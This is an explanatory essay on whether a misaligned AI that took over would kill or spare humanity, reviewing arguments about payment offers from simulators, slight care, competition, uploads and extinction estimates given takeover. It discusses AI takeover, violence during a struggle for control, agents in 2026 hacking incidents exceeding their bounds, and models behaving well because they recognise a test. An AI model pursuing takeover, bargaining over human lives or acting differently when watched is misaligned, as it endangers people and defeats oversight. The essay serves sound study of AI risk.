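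Soares and Matolcsi disagree about whether a machine could tell a simulation from reality. Soares expects it to recognise reality by the amount of computing power available, for instance by solving problems whose answers are easy to check but very hard to find. He also doubts that anyone could fake a stock market's reaction to superintelligent trades without simulating a great many human brains. Matolcsi replies that the simulators could interfere with the machine's senses and even its thoughts, although he has moral doubts about tampering with its mind. Such interference seems enough to make a young machine unsure whether it is in a simulation.

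### Who would pay, and for whom?

Soares's most important objection is that there may be almost no one who could pay. People who have lost to a machine own nothing, so the payment must come from elsewhere. It might come from parts of a very large universe where similar people succeeded, or from other branches of history where people succeeded, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right and such branches exist. He points out that a 20 per cent chance of success does not mean that people succeed in a fifth of the branches. The outcome may be the same in almost all of them, and the 20 per cent may only reflect our uncertainty about which outcome it is.

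He illustrates this with 75 quantum events, each as likely as a coin landing heads, that would all have had to go differently for humanity to win. The branches where they did would have only one part in 2^75, or about 4 × 10^22, of the weight of the branches where people died. That number is within Ord's range for the reachable stars, so even if the survivors traded away everything they had, they could get roughly one star, and possibly less, for the people in the other branches.

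Matolcsi answers that the payers don't need to be the same people. They could come from a history that split from ours 200 years ago, or from any civilisation similar enough to think of the same offer. Soares concedes that 75 such events would very probably be enough if they began 50 years ago, because different people would have been born. But these more distant survivors would have many more lost populations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

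For a machine that cares about the total number of paperclips everywhere, the number of simulations isn't important. What matters is how much the winners pay overall. If humans win in a share p of the relevant worlds and pay a fraction f of what they have, and sparing people costs a fraction c, the machine gains from the trade if

p × f > (1 − p) × c

If sparing people takes a billionth of the machine's resources and the winners pay a millionth of theirs, p, the probability of winning, needs to be only about 0.1 per cent for the payment to be large enough. If p were 1 in 2^75, no payment would be.

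This is why Christiano is more hopeful than Soares. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that even weak reasons to cooperate are enough when a machine would give up so little by sparing humans, and that humans would give up far more than a billionth of a universe to survive. In a broader version of the argument, a machine treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do. It might then care very slightly about whatever matters a lot to other civilisations, expecting them to do the same for its goals. Soares replied that this idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

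#### Why us?

Distant payers might also want something other than human survival. Soares asks why a simulator would reward a machine for sparing people rather than for building giant gold obelisks. The machine might have to consider countless possible simulators whose conflicting wishes would cancel out. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of people like us have the most obvious reason to simulate this moment. He published his offer partly so that a future machine could read it and know that some humans would pay.

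One commenter objected that a machine that won could run its own simulations and reward young machines for ignoring people. Matolcsi answers that running simulations takes few resources compared with providing the rewards. On this view, someone who desperately wants the Earth to survive will give up many planets for it, whereas a machine that wants to make paperclips has no reason to give up more than the one planet it would gain.

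The discussion produced a broader proposal, a kind of insurance pool in which many evolved species agree to pay each other's rogue machines. Soares thought the premiums would be high because the members' failures would tend to be correlated. After a private exchange with Matolcsi, he later conceded that simulators could match their offers to machines that really exist, for example by waiting for young civilisations in their own territory to build one, and that the share of aliens who would pay out of obligation is not vanishingly small. He still thinks the arrangement amounts to aliens buying people, and he expects the result to be odd rather than pleasant.

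#### Why not a copy?

Soares also suggests that members of the pool might not pay the machine on Earth. They could save the fee by working out what a lost civilisation had been like and recreating its people in their own simulation, though the original people would still be dead. A paid machine might also try to satisfy its buyers with uploads.

Matolcsi's prices go some way towards solving the second problem. He would pay ten planets if the machine left people alone, with deductions for anyone it killed, but only two if it killed everyone and ran their uploads. Suppose the uploads cost the machine practically nothing. Leaving people alive is then the better choice if

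10q − (1 − q) > 2q

or if q is more than one in nine. The cheaper option therefore raises the threshold only slightly, from 9 to 11 per cent. But this works only if the payers really do value living people so much more than copies, and a civilisation that lived mostly as uploads itself might not.

### Would anyone keep the bargain?

The future civilisation would already have survived, so it would get nothing from its payments. Several commenters thought this made the promise worthless. One compared it to a child who vows to spend all his adult wealth on comics and action figures. Matolcsi said that a child who promised a hundred-millionth of his wealth might well keep his word. The commenter replied that people who had run out of practical uses for their wealth might miss even that much, because every planet could support more of what they valued.

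If the machine thought it had a 50% chance of being paid, it would need twice the reward, which a rich civilisation could provide. Matolcsi says a small minority could supply the whole reward, so the decision would not have to be unanimous. The trade is still a poor one for anyone who only wants as many good lives as possible, because it gives up ten planets to save one. Matolcsi would make it anyway, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die.

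The offer is coherent, and it doesn't require the machine to be kind. But no one can calculate q, and the machine might not reason the way the argument requires. It might refuse to give up a real planet for a reward from simulators it had never seen, as many shrewd people would. An impatient machine might also be unwilling to accept the delay.

The offer protects people least during the takeover. A machine fighting for control has the rest of the universe to lose, so a deduction from the ten planets on offer would hardly affect its choice of weapons. Matolcsi himself expects that it would kill many people if that made it more likely to win.

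## Might it care about people a little, and would a little be enough?

A machine that wanted people to live would spare them without any payment. Slight care is a preference for human survival on which an agent would spend only a tiny share of its resources. It could be enough if keeping people alive takes only about a billionth of a patient machine's resources. Christiano thinks a misaligned machine might well end up with such a preference. Soares and Yudkowsky think it almost certainly would not, and that most preferences resembling it would do people no good.

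### A hundred dollars a year

A trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano points out that societies would spend far more than that on many minor causes, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. A machine that wouldn't spend even a trillionth of its resources on people would have to be much more single-minded than we are. He could accept that the chance of a machine caring slightly about people is as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10 per cent.

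He made the case at greater length in a separate exchange with Soares. He defines kindness as respecting the preferences of weaker agents that already exist, and measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on this. He puts humanity's share above a millionth.

Christiano expects training to leave a machine with many loosely connected preferences, and the more it has, the better the chance that one of them is kind. Suppose a machine has 1,000 preferences of equal weight, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being kind. The chance that at least one is kind is then 63 per cent. That preference would receive a thousandth of the machine's resources, a million times what people might need. If each preference had only a one in a million chance of being kind, the chance of at least one kind preference would fall to 0.1 per cent. Yudkowsky also assumes messy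 goals when he argues that a machine would have at least one goal without limit, so he can't easily reject that assumption here. He has to show that kind goals are much rarer than goals without limit.

Competition would do little to remove such a small preference, at least once the machine was rich. If a machine spent a billionth of its income on people while its industry doubled 44 times, from humanity's present power use to the Sun's whole output, it would end up only about three parts in 100 million smaller than a rival that spent nothing. But while the machine still shared the Earth with people, protecting their farmland and climate would take far more than a billionth of its resources. One reader of the debate feared that competition in those early years would eliminate the kinder systems before they could agree to stop competing. Another replied that a system could put power first for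 as long as it had to and act on its kindness later, which would work only if people were still alive by then.

Christiano's other evidence is that humans, the one intelligent species we can examine, are slightly kind. Any species that built a powerful machine would want to know whether the machine would be kind to them, so we aren't asking about kindness just because humans happen to have it. Someone who argued that machines will enjoy art because humans do, by contrast, would be picking a human trait and expecting to find it everywhere.

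Several readers thought Christiano was flattering humanity, which spends far more on eating animals than on protecting them. He answered that people kill cows to get something they want, and wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. A patient machine without rivals would gain almost nothing, relative to its size, by killing people.

### Is human kindness an accident?

Soares's *Niceness is unnatural* gives several reasons to doubt that training would produce kindness. Kindness presumably helped our ancestors have more children by making alliances easier, but a reputation for honesty or a mind that allies can inspect could serve the same purpose. Human kindness also depends on many details, such as how long patience lasts and what counts as cheating. If those details were different in a machine, we might not call its behaviour kind. Empathy may even depend on a quirk of the brain. If people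 use the same machinery to understand others as to understand themselves, imagining someone else's pain can hurt. A machine built differently might understand that pain without minding it.

Yudkowsky has a similar list of about ten accidents of human history that he thinks made people kinder, including the need to trade favours and the influence of religion. Christiano thinks the list is evidence against Yudkowsky's view. If ten unrelated things each made humans a little kinder, other minds would probably have some such influences too, and with so many influences, the differences between minds would tend to average out.

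Whether he is right depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten, and a machine has an even chance of having each one. The machine has a 99.9 per cent chance of being slightly kind if any one cause is enough, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if it needs all ten. Soares describes kindness as an intricate mechanism, which suggests that many parts have to be present together. Christiano's argument needs only a trace of kindness, which seems easier to get from a few of the parts.

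He does find one opposing argument compelling. Evolution mostly shaped humans before they were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI system as it becomes more capable. If a clever system did better in training by being unkind, further training would eventually remove its kindness. He doubts that this applies to most training, where being good to people is usually rewarded.

### The problem of substitutes

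Yudkowsky and Soares discuss these hopes in "Its Favorite Things", the fifth chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the online *Resources for Chapter 5*, two of their central points are that AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly and that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

The point about efficiency applies even to a machine with some preference related to humans. The AI research pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber believed that a machine with a taste for simplicity would love humans, because they are so good at finding simple explanations. The company xAI has proposed making its AI care about truth and curiosity, partly on the theory that such an AI would find people interesting. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* replies by imagining a machine that loves symmetry.

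A machine that valued symmetry might care a little about people, because they are roughly symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels. But it could make far more symmetrical objects without them. Even if only humans would do, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the clones using as few resources as possible. Farmers who wanted eggs and meat did something like this to chickens. They bred birds that laid more and grew faster, until some could not walk under the weight of their breasts, and kept them in whatever conditions produced the cheapest eggs.

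This argument holds even if human atoms are worth nothing. It removes a reason for keeping people alive, and the machine could then kill them by taking the land and sunlight they need. The table gives examples of preferences that involve people without protecting them.

| What the machine wants | What might satisfy it best | Does it need the people now alive? |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical objects | Crystals or machine parts | No |
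| Conversation that sounds human | Software that produces it | No |
| Human approval | Altered brains, or simulated people who praise it | Only after changing them |
| The survival of the human species | A small breeding population in cheap housing | Very few of them |
| That the people now alive get what they want | Leaving them alive and asking them | Yes |

Only the last preference is kindness in Christiano's sense. A man who simply likes having a dog can replace it when it falls ill, but if he cares about that particular dog, he takes it to the vet.

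#### Pandas and parasites

Some people hope that machines would preserve humans the way conservationists preserve wildlife. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, in the book's supplement, answers that people protect the parts of nature they happen to like. They help pandas a great deal but the giant earwig very little. With better technology, people might also redesign the parasites whose larvae eat their way out of living animals, and few would call this a failure of conservation. A machine with a similar drive might breed humans who never felt lonely, or who had no music, because it found loneliness or music as unpleasant as we find the parasites.

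The authors accept that people can care slightly about almost anything. They predict that at least one reader of the book's parable about aliens with strong views on nests will probably bring forty-one stones into the house to prove the point. But they suspect that picking up preferences so freely is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure. Even if a machine did the same, they expect its other preferences to distort any kindness it acquired.

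*Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* describes how a preference for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong. The machine might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the moral standards of the 2020s forever, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. These examples are meant to show how many ways there are to care, not to predict what would happen. The paper adds that a machine with a few human-like values would not necessarily act on a weaker version of all human values. If it had all of them except our liking for novelty, it might make people repeat the same perfect day endlessly.

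#### Asking first

Soares told Christiano that he doubted that even humans are kind in the required sense. He said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. An agent may be unwilling to give up even a millionth of its resources to satisfy others' preferences if it could use them for something similar that it prefers.

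Christiano thought that if most people tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated it, they would try something else. He imagined a weaker species wondering whether humans would kill them when they arrived. One of the creatures predicts that the humans' idea of help will be as bad as murder. Christiano thought this creature was wrong, because people usually consult those they want to help and leave them some freedom, without first working out a complete theory of what is good for them.

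Soares replied that the creatures might agree to every step and still end up with an outcome they would have hated at the start, like a teenager with the power to make a foolish philosophy permanent. But the exchange moved him a little towards thinking that a misaligned machine might keep people and warp them rather than kill them.

Christiano has the stronger argument on the narrower question of survival, because asking people whether they want to die is much simpler than working out what would make their lives go well over thousands of years. But he was describing how humans would treat another species, and a machine would need to have acquired the habit of asking.

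### Would kindness survive reflection?

A superintelligence might also examine and revise its own preferences. Oliver Habryka, who joined the exchange, suspects that ideas such as "weak agent" and even "preference" would stop making sense to it as it came to understand the world better. He compares them to the idea of gods. A pre-modern person might be shocked that later generations did nothing for the gods in the sky, but those generations had stopped thinking that the word referred to anything; they had not become cruel. Habryka expects that, after enough reflection, he himself would no longer give special weight to whoever was alive in 2022.

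Greenblatt objected that this seems to imply that humans, if they thought for long enough, would choose to let humanity die out and use the resources for something else. He finds that implausible, especially when the people concerned want to live. The comparison with gods is also weaker than it looks, because people gave up sacrifices after deciding that nobody was there to receive them. A machine that studied humans closely would find that they exist and object to dying.

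*Niceness is unnatural* gives a more worrying example: a machine that is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. When it notices the inconsistency, it could extend its kindness to people it can't see, or decide the kindness was a mistake and remove it. Soares thinks small differences in how a machine settles such conflicts would have large effects on what it ends up wanting.

Another participant replied that an agent which cared at all about kindness would guide its reflection to avoid an unkind result. Bostrom's argument that agents try to keep their goals supports this, but it applies best to a machine whose goals are already settled. A machine with a mix of half-formed habits might have no clear basis for choosing which to protect.

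### Machines that learn from people

Most of this debate concerns minds in general, which some readers thought was a mistake. The first very powerful systems will probably be developed from language models, which learn to predict human writing. Developers then train these models with feedback that rewards helpful, harmless answers. Such a system would start with roughly the human range of behaviour, and the feedback would push it towards the kinder end. Kundu and colleagues found that training a model on the single principle of doing what is best for humanity made it about as harmless as training it on many specific rules.

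The human range is wide, though, and includes Stalin as well as the Buddha. A model can also learn to write kind sentences without wanting to be kind, as an actor can play a doctor without being able to treat anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a system that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not therefore 95 per cent nice, because its reasons for behaving well may stop applying once it has more power.

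#### What models choose

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models have values of their own. They had models choose repeatedly between two outcomes, one of which might be a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They found that a utility function, which scores every outcome so that the model prefers the one with the higher score, could represent a model's choices. More capable models also made more coherent choices. If the result holds, stronger systems would have increasingly definite values, including some that nobody intended.

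Critics answer that it is easy to fit scores to a fixed list of choices. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, therefore tested whether the preferences carry over to new cases. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They turned each of a set of outcomes from the earlier study into a ladder of seven statements, from least to most attractive, and kept 100 ladders after checking them. Each model compared every rung with 30 other statements, 20 times each. It passed a comparison if it never chose a higher rung less often than a lower one.

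| Model | Passed with reasoning off | Passed with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that even the most capable models are significantly incoherent and that greater capability doesn't fix this, since Mini beat the full-sized model in both columns. Letting a model reason before answering helped much more.

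The test is strict, because a model fails if its scores dip even slightly anywhere on the ladder. Seven different scores in random order would rise at every step only about once in 5,000 tries, so the models are far from choosing at random. But a model could also pass a comparison by rejecting all seven rungs. The results suggest that these models have real tendencies, but not the settled values that a utility function implies.

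#### Whether they act on it

A machine's preference for human survival would protect people only if it affected what the machine did. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models produce better work for outcomes they rank highly. The researchers first worked out each model's rankings, then gave it writing or other tasks and told it that the work would lead to either a highly ranked or a poorly ranked outcome. Judges who didn't know which outcome the model had been given found the work no better when that outcome was highly ranked, although other cues did change its quality. A model might therefore choose human survival over extinction every time and still make no extra effort to bring it about.

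A model's past choices are a better guide to its behaviour in a new setting than its own statements are. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain results. The preferences inferred from these choices described the models' later actions much better than the models' statements did. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews earlier work with similar conclusions, including a finding that models' apparent consistency depends strongly on how researchers ask the questions.

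None of these experiments tests a model's kindness under serious pressure. The closest to such a test may be the hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, when any restraint the agents had learned in training was not enough to keep them within bounds. But the agents were not choosing whether anyone should live, so the incidents show little about how they would make that choice.

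These experiments also can't measure slight care. They show which of two outcomes a model picks, and almost any model would presumably pick human survival if that didn't interfere with its other goals. Nobody has found a way to test whether a system would give up a billionth of everything to keep people alive. Models can often recognise a test, according to work by Needham and colleagues that *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites, so good behaviour in one may be a response to being tested. A superintelligence would also have options that no present model has, such as replacing people with something it liked better, and present models can't show how they would decide if they had those options.

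### When a little would not be enough

Even a machine with the right kind of preference might let people die. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lists three conditions under which slight care would fail to protect people from the machine's industrial expansion. He guesses there is about a 20 per cent chance that something like this would make slight care insufficient.

Impatience is one reason a little care might not be enough, since an impatient machine that cares only slightly may not accept even a month's delay to spare people. Greenblatt notes that preferences other than ordinary impatience could have the same effect.

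Another is a race that the competitors can't agree to slow down, if a machine would have to give up a substantial share of its resources to save people. In the worst case, the race boils the oceans and people can live only in huge shelters, which take time and material to build. One commenter in the debate on kindness expects competition between machines to use up most of what they have. Greenblatt is more optimistic that the machines would reach an agreement before that happened.

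The third condition is neglect. People and organisations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities that have nothing to do with their main work. If a company earns $100 billion a year, a billionth of that is $100, which is less than the cost of a meeting to decide how to spend it. A machine could similarly have a faint wish to keep people alive, know about it, and never get round to acting on it.

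Greenblatt thinks this is plausible but unlikely. A machine that controlled a star would have less excuse than a company, because a billionth of the Sun's output is about 20,000 times the power humanity uses, enough to run an enormous department with no other duties. The risk is greater earlier, when the machine has much less to spare and could decide to protect the climate too late.

Slight care would also do little to prevent killing during the takeover, or to restrain a machine that wanted people dead. Greenblatt thinks only a strong preference for human survival, among the machine's main aims, would make a large difference in those cases.

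### What slight care might buy

A reader of Greenblatt's notes described a machine that would keep people alive and give them almost nothing else. It loses one point for every living person it kills. It gains 1,000 points from each star it uses itself, but only ten from each star it lets people use. It would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing everyone on Earth, but it would never let them have a star to use as they liked.

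People in its care might keep the whole Earth, live in shelters on a ruined planet, or exist only as uploads. A machine that cared less would be more likely to choose the options that used fewer resources. Christiano thinks a machine willing to use only a trillionth of its resources on people might not keep them in their bodies, but that at a billionth nobody would have to die.

If the machine preserved Earth, humanity would have survived by anyone's definition, although people would no longer decide what happened beyond Earth, or perhaps on it. If it kept people in shelters instead, they would still be alive, but they would depend on it for air and food and would have lost nearly everywhere humans had ever lived. The machine would also decide how many children they could have and whether anyone could leave.

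People disagree most about uploads. Greenblatt asks whether the person consents, but Soares says that most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them. If a machine destroyed their bodies and later ran a copy of their brains, they would call that dying. The copy would remember their lives and might claim to be the same person, but the machine could run two copies at once, and they could hardly both be the original person. Uploads would also be easy to alter. The book's supplement describes a machine that leaves digitised people alone in a simulated world, where the first person to gain control of it rules the others until the stars burn out.

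If the machine replaced people with an improved imitation of humanity, Soares wouldn't count that as survival either. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, he and Yudkowsky treat all these outcomes as remote possibilities that shouldn't distract from the likely one, in which everyone dies. They would also regard a small, happy human reserve as a tragedy, because people could have filled the stars. Shulman objected in the earlier discussion that most people care much more about whether they and their families are killed than about who controls distant galaxies. For them, the difference between a reserve and extinction would matter more than losing the stars.

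## What odds have been put on human extinction after a machine takeover?

A few researchers have guessed how likely it is that everyone would die if misaligned machines seized power. Their numbers are judgements, because no takeover has happened and nobody can count how often one ends in extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. An explicit guess is still useful because it shows which beliefs the answer depends on.

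The guesses are also conditional, and leave open how likely a takeover is. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks a risk down as

R = H × E × V

where H is the probability of a hazard, E is the value of what it threatens and V is how vulnerable that is. If the hazard is a takeover and E is the 8.2 billion people alive, an estimate of deaths given a takeover supplies only V. In the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, puts the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at about 35 per cent. He mostly accepts Greenblatt's estimates that half of all people would then die on average and that extinction would be 25 per cent likely. Multiplying gives 1.4 billion expected deaths and a 9 per cent chance of extinction.

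Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His estimate is not necessarily more hopeful than Greenblatt's 25 per cent, because it allows for the chance that no takeover happens, while Greenblatt's assumes one. If all the danger came from takeovers, a 40 per cent chance of takeover combined with Greenblatt's figure would give a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

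### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research set out the calculation in most detail. He starts with deaths from the machine's industrial expansion:

1. He thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the machine has at least a small motive to keep people alive. This covers payment from aliens or distant traders as well as any care of its own.
2. He puts the chance that a small motive would fail to protect people at 20 per cent. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 68 per cent, which he rounds to 70.
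3. He sees a 30 per cent chance of a strong motive, on which the machine would spend more than a thousandth of its resources. Allowing for this, he lowers the 20 per cent to about 15, which raises the chance of protection to 72 per cent.
4. The machine might not want to expand quickly at all. He therefore trims the remaining 28 per cent and settles on a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

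He then adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction from hostile aims and 5 per cent from the takeover itself. The three figures add up to 24 per cent, or a little over 22 if the causes are independent, and he rounds the total to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects 35 per cent of people to die on average, which adds 26 percentage points. About half of all people therefore die "in expectation". This is an average over very different futures, not a prediction that half of humanity will die.

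Greenblatt's estimate depends partly on how he defines extinction and death. For him, extinction means that every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. This excludes cases where a remnant dies out after 400 years in shelters or where people knowingly choose to end the species. He counts unwanted uploading as death, so a machine that scanned everyone against their will could cause extinction even if billions of emulated people remained. He has since said that he pictured most of the deaths happening within a few years, with full extinction perhaps taking much longer.

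### If the machine probably doesn't care

One commenter on the notes put the chance that the machine would have even a small motive to spare humans at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. He gave about 1 per cent to the machine's own preferences, 1 per cent to payment from humans who had survived elsewhere, and 5 to 10 per cent to trade with aliens.

It's unclear how much this raises the chance of extinction, because Greenblatt doesn't explain how he gets from 25 per cent for mass death to 15 per cent for extinction. He may think that three-fifths of such disasters would kill everyone. But 15 per cent is also the chance that the machine has no motive to spare people, and he says that everyone would die in that case. The table reworks the estimate under both readings. It keeps all his other inputs except the correction for strong care, since someone who thinks slight care is 10 per cent likely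 can't think strong care is 30 per cent likely.

| | Greenblatt's inputs | Small motive 10–15% likely, three-fifths of mass deaths are extinctions | Small motive 10–15% likely, everyone dies without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from industrial expansion | 15% | 48–50% | 85–90% |
| Extinction from any cause | 22–25% | 52–54% | 86–91% |
| People dead on average | About 50% | About 80% | About 93% |

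The last column seems closer to Greenblatt's reasoning. Under the three-fifths rule, even a machine certain to have no motive to spare people would leave some alive in over 40 per cent of cases, which contradicts what he says about such machines. Most of his disagreement with the pessimists therefore comes from the 85 per cent figure. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain that everyone would die, in effect put that figure close to zero. Soares told Scripps News that he means literally everyone on the planet.

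Another commenter, on the LessWrong copy of the Redwood Research notes, objected to the 20 per cent. The commenter argued that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. A machine that slightly liked having people around might likewise always prefer one more galaxy, however many it already had. Greenblatt replied that a small motive, as he uses the term, is a willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of everything, and that weaker preferences don't count. This answers the objection to the 20 per cent, but it makes the 85 per cent harder to defend, because fewer kinds of preference now count towards it.

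### Hardly anyone or nearly everyone

Other people have estimated different outcomes under different conditions. Christiano has put the chance that a takeover kills billions of people at about 50 per cent. This is not an estimate of extinction, since it would include a disaster that killed two billion people and spared six billion. When he joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he gave no probability, but wrote that without more robust alignment he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and that "most people could die" if that happened.

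The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful. Replying to Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, a post about people who give great weight to the very distant future, he put the chance that humanity survives beyond 2100 if AI disempowers it at more than 50 per cent, and maybe 80 per cent or more. The higher figure implies a 20 per cent chance of extinction or less. But disempowerment is broader than takeover. MacAskill expects that people would feel fairly content in most of the cases he has in mind, which suggests that many of them involve no violent seizure of power. His estimate also covers a period more than two centuries shorter than Greenblatt's.

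Levin, who expects either few deaths or almost total ones, divides the future into three:

- a 29 per cent chance of extinction, or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions
- an 8 per cent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people
- a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent

These add up to 100 per cent, so they cover every future, including those without a takeover. The 29 per cent is therefore not conditional on one. Levin goes on to say that about 89 per cent of people would die on average given a takeover. He doesn't show his working, but the number comes out if a takeover happens in exactly the 37 per cent of futures where more than 1 per cent of people die, and if half of people die on average in the middle group:

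(29 + 8 × 0.5) / 37 = 0.89

On the same assumptions, the chance of extinction or a tiny remnant given a takeover is 29/37, or 78 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but it excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If 20 of the 63 points were bloodless takeovers, average deaths given a takeover would fall to 58 per cent. Much of Levin's disagreement with MacAskill may be about whether such takeovers happen.

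Levin argues that death tolls between small and total are unlikely, partly because defences tend to hold until they collapse. Hospitals and drug factories keep deaths in a pandemic low, but deaths can jump more than tenfold once they fail, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. This is a good reason to expect sudden jumps in deaths, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody survives them. Even when medicine could do almost nothing against it, the Black Death left perhaps half to two-thirds of Europe's people alive. But a hostile machine, unlike a plague, could search for survivors.

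One of MacAskill's fellow commenters, Linch, also found death rates below 5 per cent or above 95 per cent more plausible than rates around 35 per cent. Greenblatt's estimate is compatible with this view because his 35 per cent death rate for the futures without extinction is an average. It would be about the same if almost everyone lived in two-thirds of those futures and almost everyone died in the rest.

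### What the surveys ask

No published survey result isolates the chance of extinction given a takeover. The closest are some small polls, *Quick polls on AGI doom*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025. They are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Twelve people estimated the chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life given AGI, and the median was 15 per cent. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15 per cent, but only five to seven people answered.

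Taken at face value, these answers make mass death and bloodless disempowerment equally likely, which is close to Christiano's even split, but there are far too few answers to support his estimate. A catastrophe could also happen without a takeover, and mass death would not necessarily mean extinction.

The survey of AI safety leaders had a larger sample, but its question was less useful because it combined extinction with permanent disempowerment. In February 2026 its organisers asked people attending a summit on existential risk, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent, and their answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. One respondent put extinction itself below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. Critics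 in the comments also pointed out that the summit drew heavily on one circle of like-minded people.

Public polls cover extinction by any route, not only by machine takeover. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered American voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues.

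### Whether the difference matters

Greenblatt doesn't think moderate disagreements about these numbers should change what anyone does. He would put about the same effort into preventing a takeover whether it would kill 25 per cent of people on average or 90 per cent, because the survivors would lose control of the future either way. Levin agrees that the difference matters little in deciding what to do.

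This seems right even for someone who cares only about people alive today. Preventing a takeover that was otherwise certain would save 4.1 billion lives on average if it would have killed half of humanity, and 7.4 billion if it would have killed 90 per cent. The second number is less than twice the first, while estimates of the overall risk differ far more. In a forecasting tournament cited by one commenter on the safety leaders' survey, experts and expert forecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent, even without the most extreme tenth of answers.

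The numbers matter more to someone choosing between kinds of protection. Greenblatt notes that some measures might reduce deaths from failed takeovers without stopping a takeover in the long run. Better pandemic defences could be one such measure, and they would help much more if most deaths came during the struggle for control than if they came later, from a machine boiling the oceans.

Hutchinson cares about extinction for a different reason. She thinks it is very hard to affect the distant future on purpose, and extinction looks like one of the few events whose effects would clearly last. MacAskill answers that machines would spread to the stars whether or not humans survived, so work on AI safety affects who guides the future more than whether civilisation continues. If he is right, then for a longtermist, the importance of preventing a takeover depends little on whether humans would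 survive it. Their survival would still matter to the humans themselves.

Researchers have more reason to keep the outcomes apart when they speak to the public. Benthall, who took his title from a phrase of the AI researcher Samuel Marks, asks which outcomes are supposed to be similarly bad to extinction. Researchers often quote a single "p(doom)", and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some of them mean literal extinction while others include milder disasters. About 80 per cent of the 21 people who answered the forum's poll on the meaning of "doom" did not count disempowerment. The poll's author concluded that anyone who gives a figure should say whether it includes disempowerment.

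The ambiguity could mislead people badly. If the safety leaders' 25 per cent referred entirely to a takeover, and Greenblatt's odds of extinction after a takeover applied, the chance of extinction would be about 6 per cent. But someone who heard "a 25 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment" could easily believe that their children had a one in four chance of being killed.

A strict figure for extinction can mislead in the other direction. One option in the forum's poll was a machine that keeps about a thousand humans alive in a space station forever. Humanity would not be extinct, but only one person in eight million would have survived. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by giving the share of people they expect to die as well as the chance of extinction.
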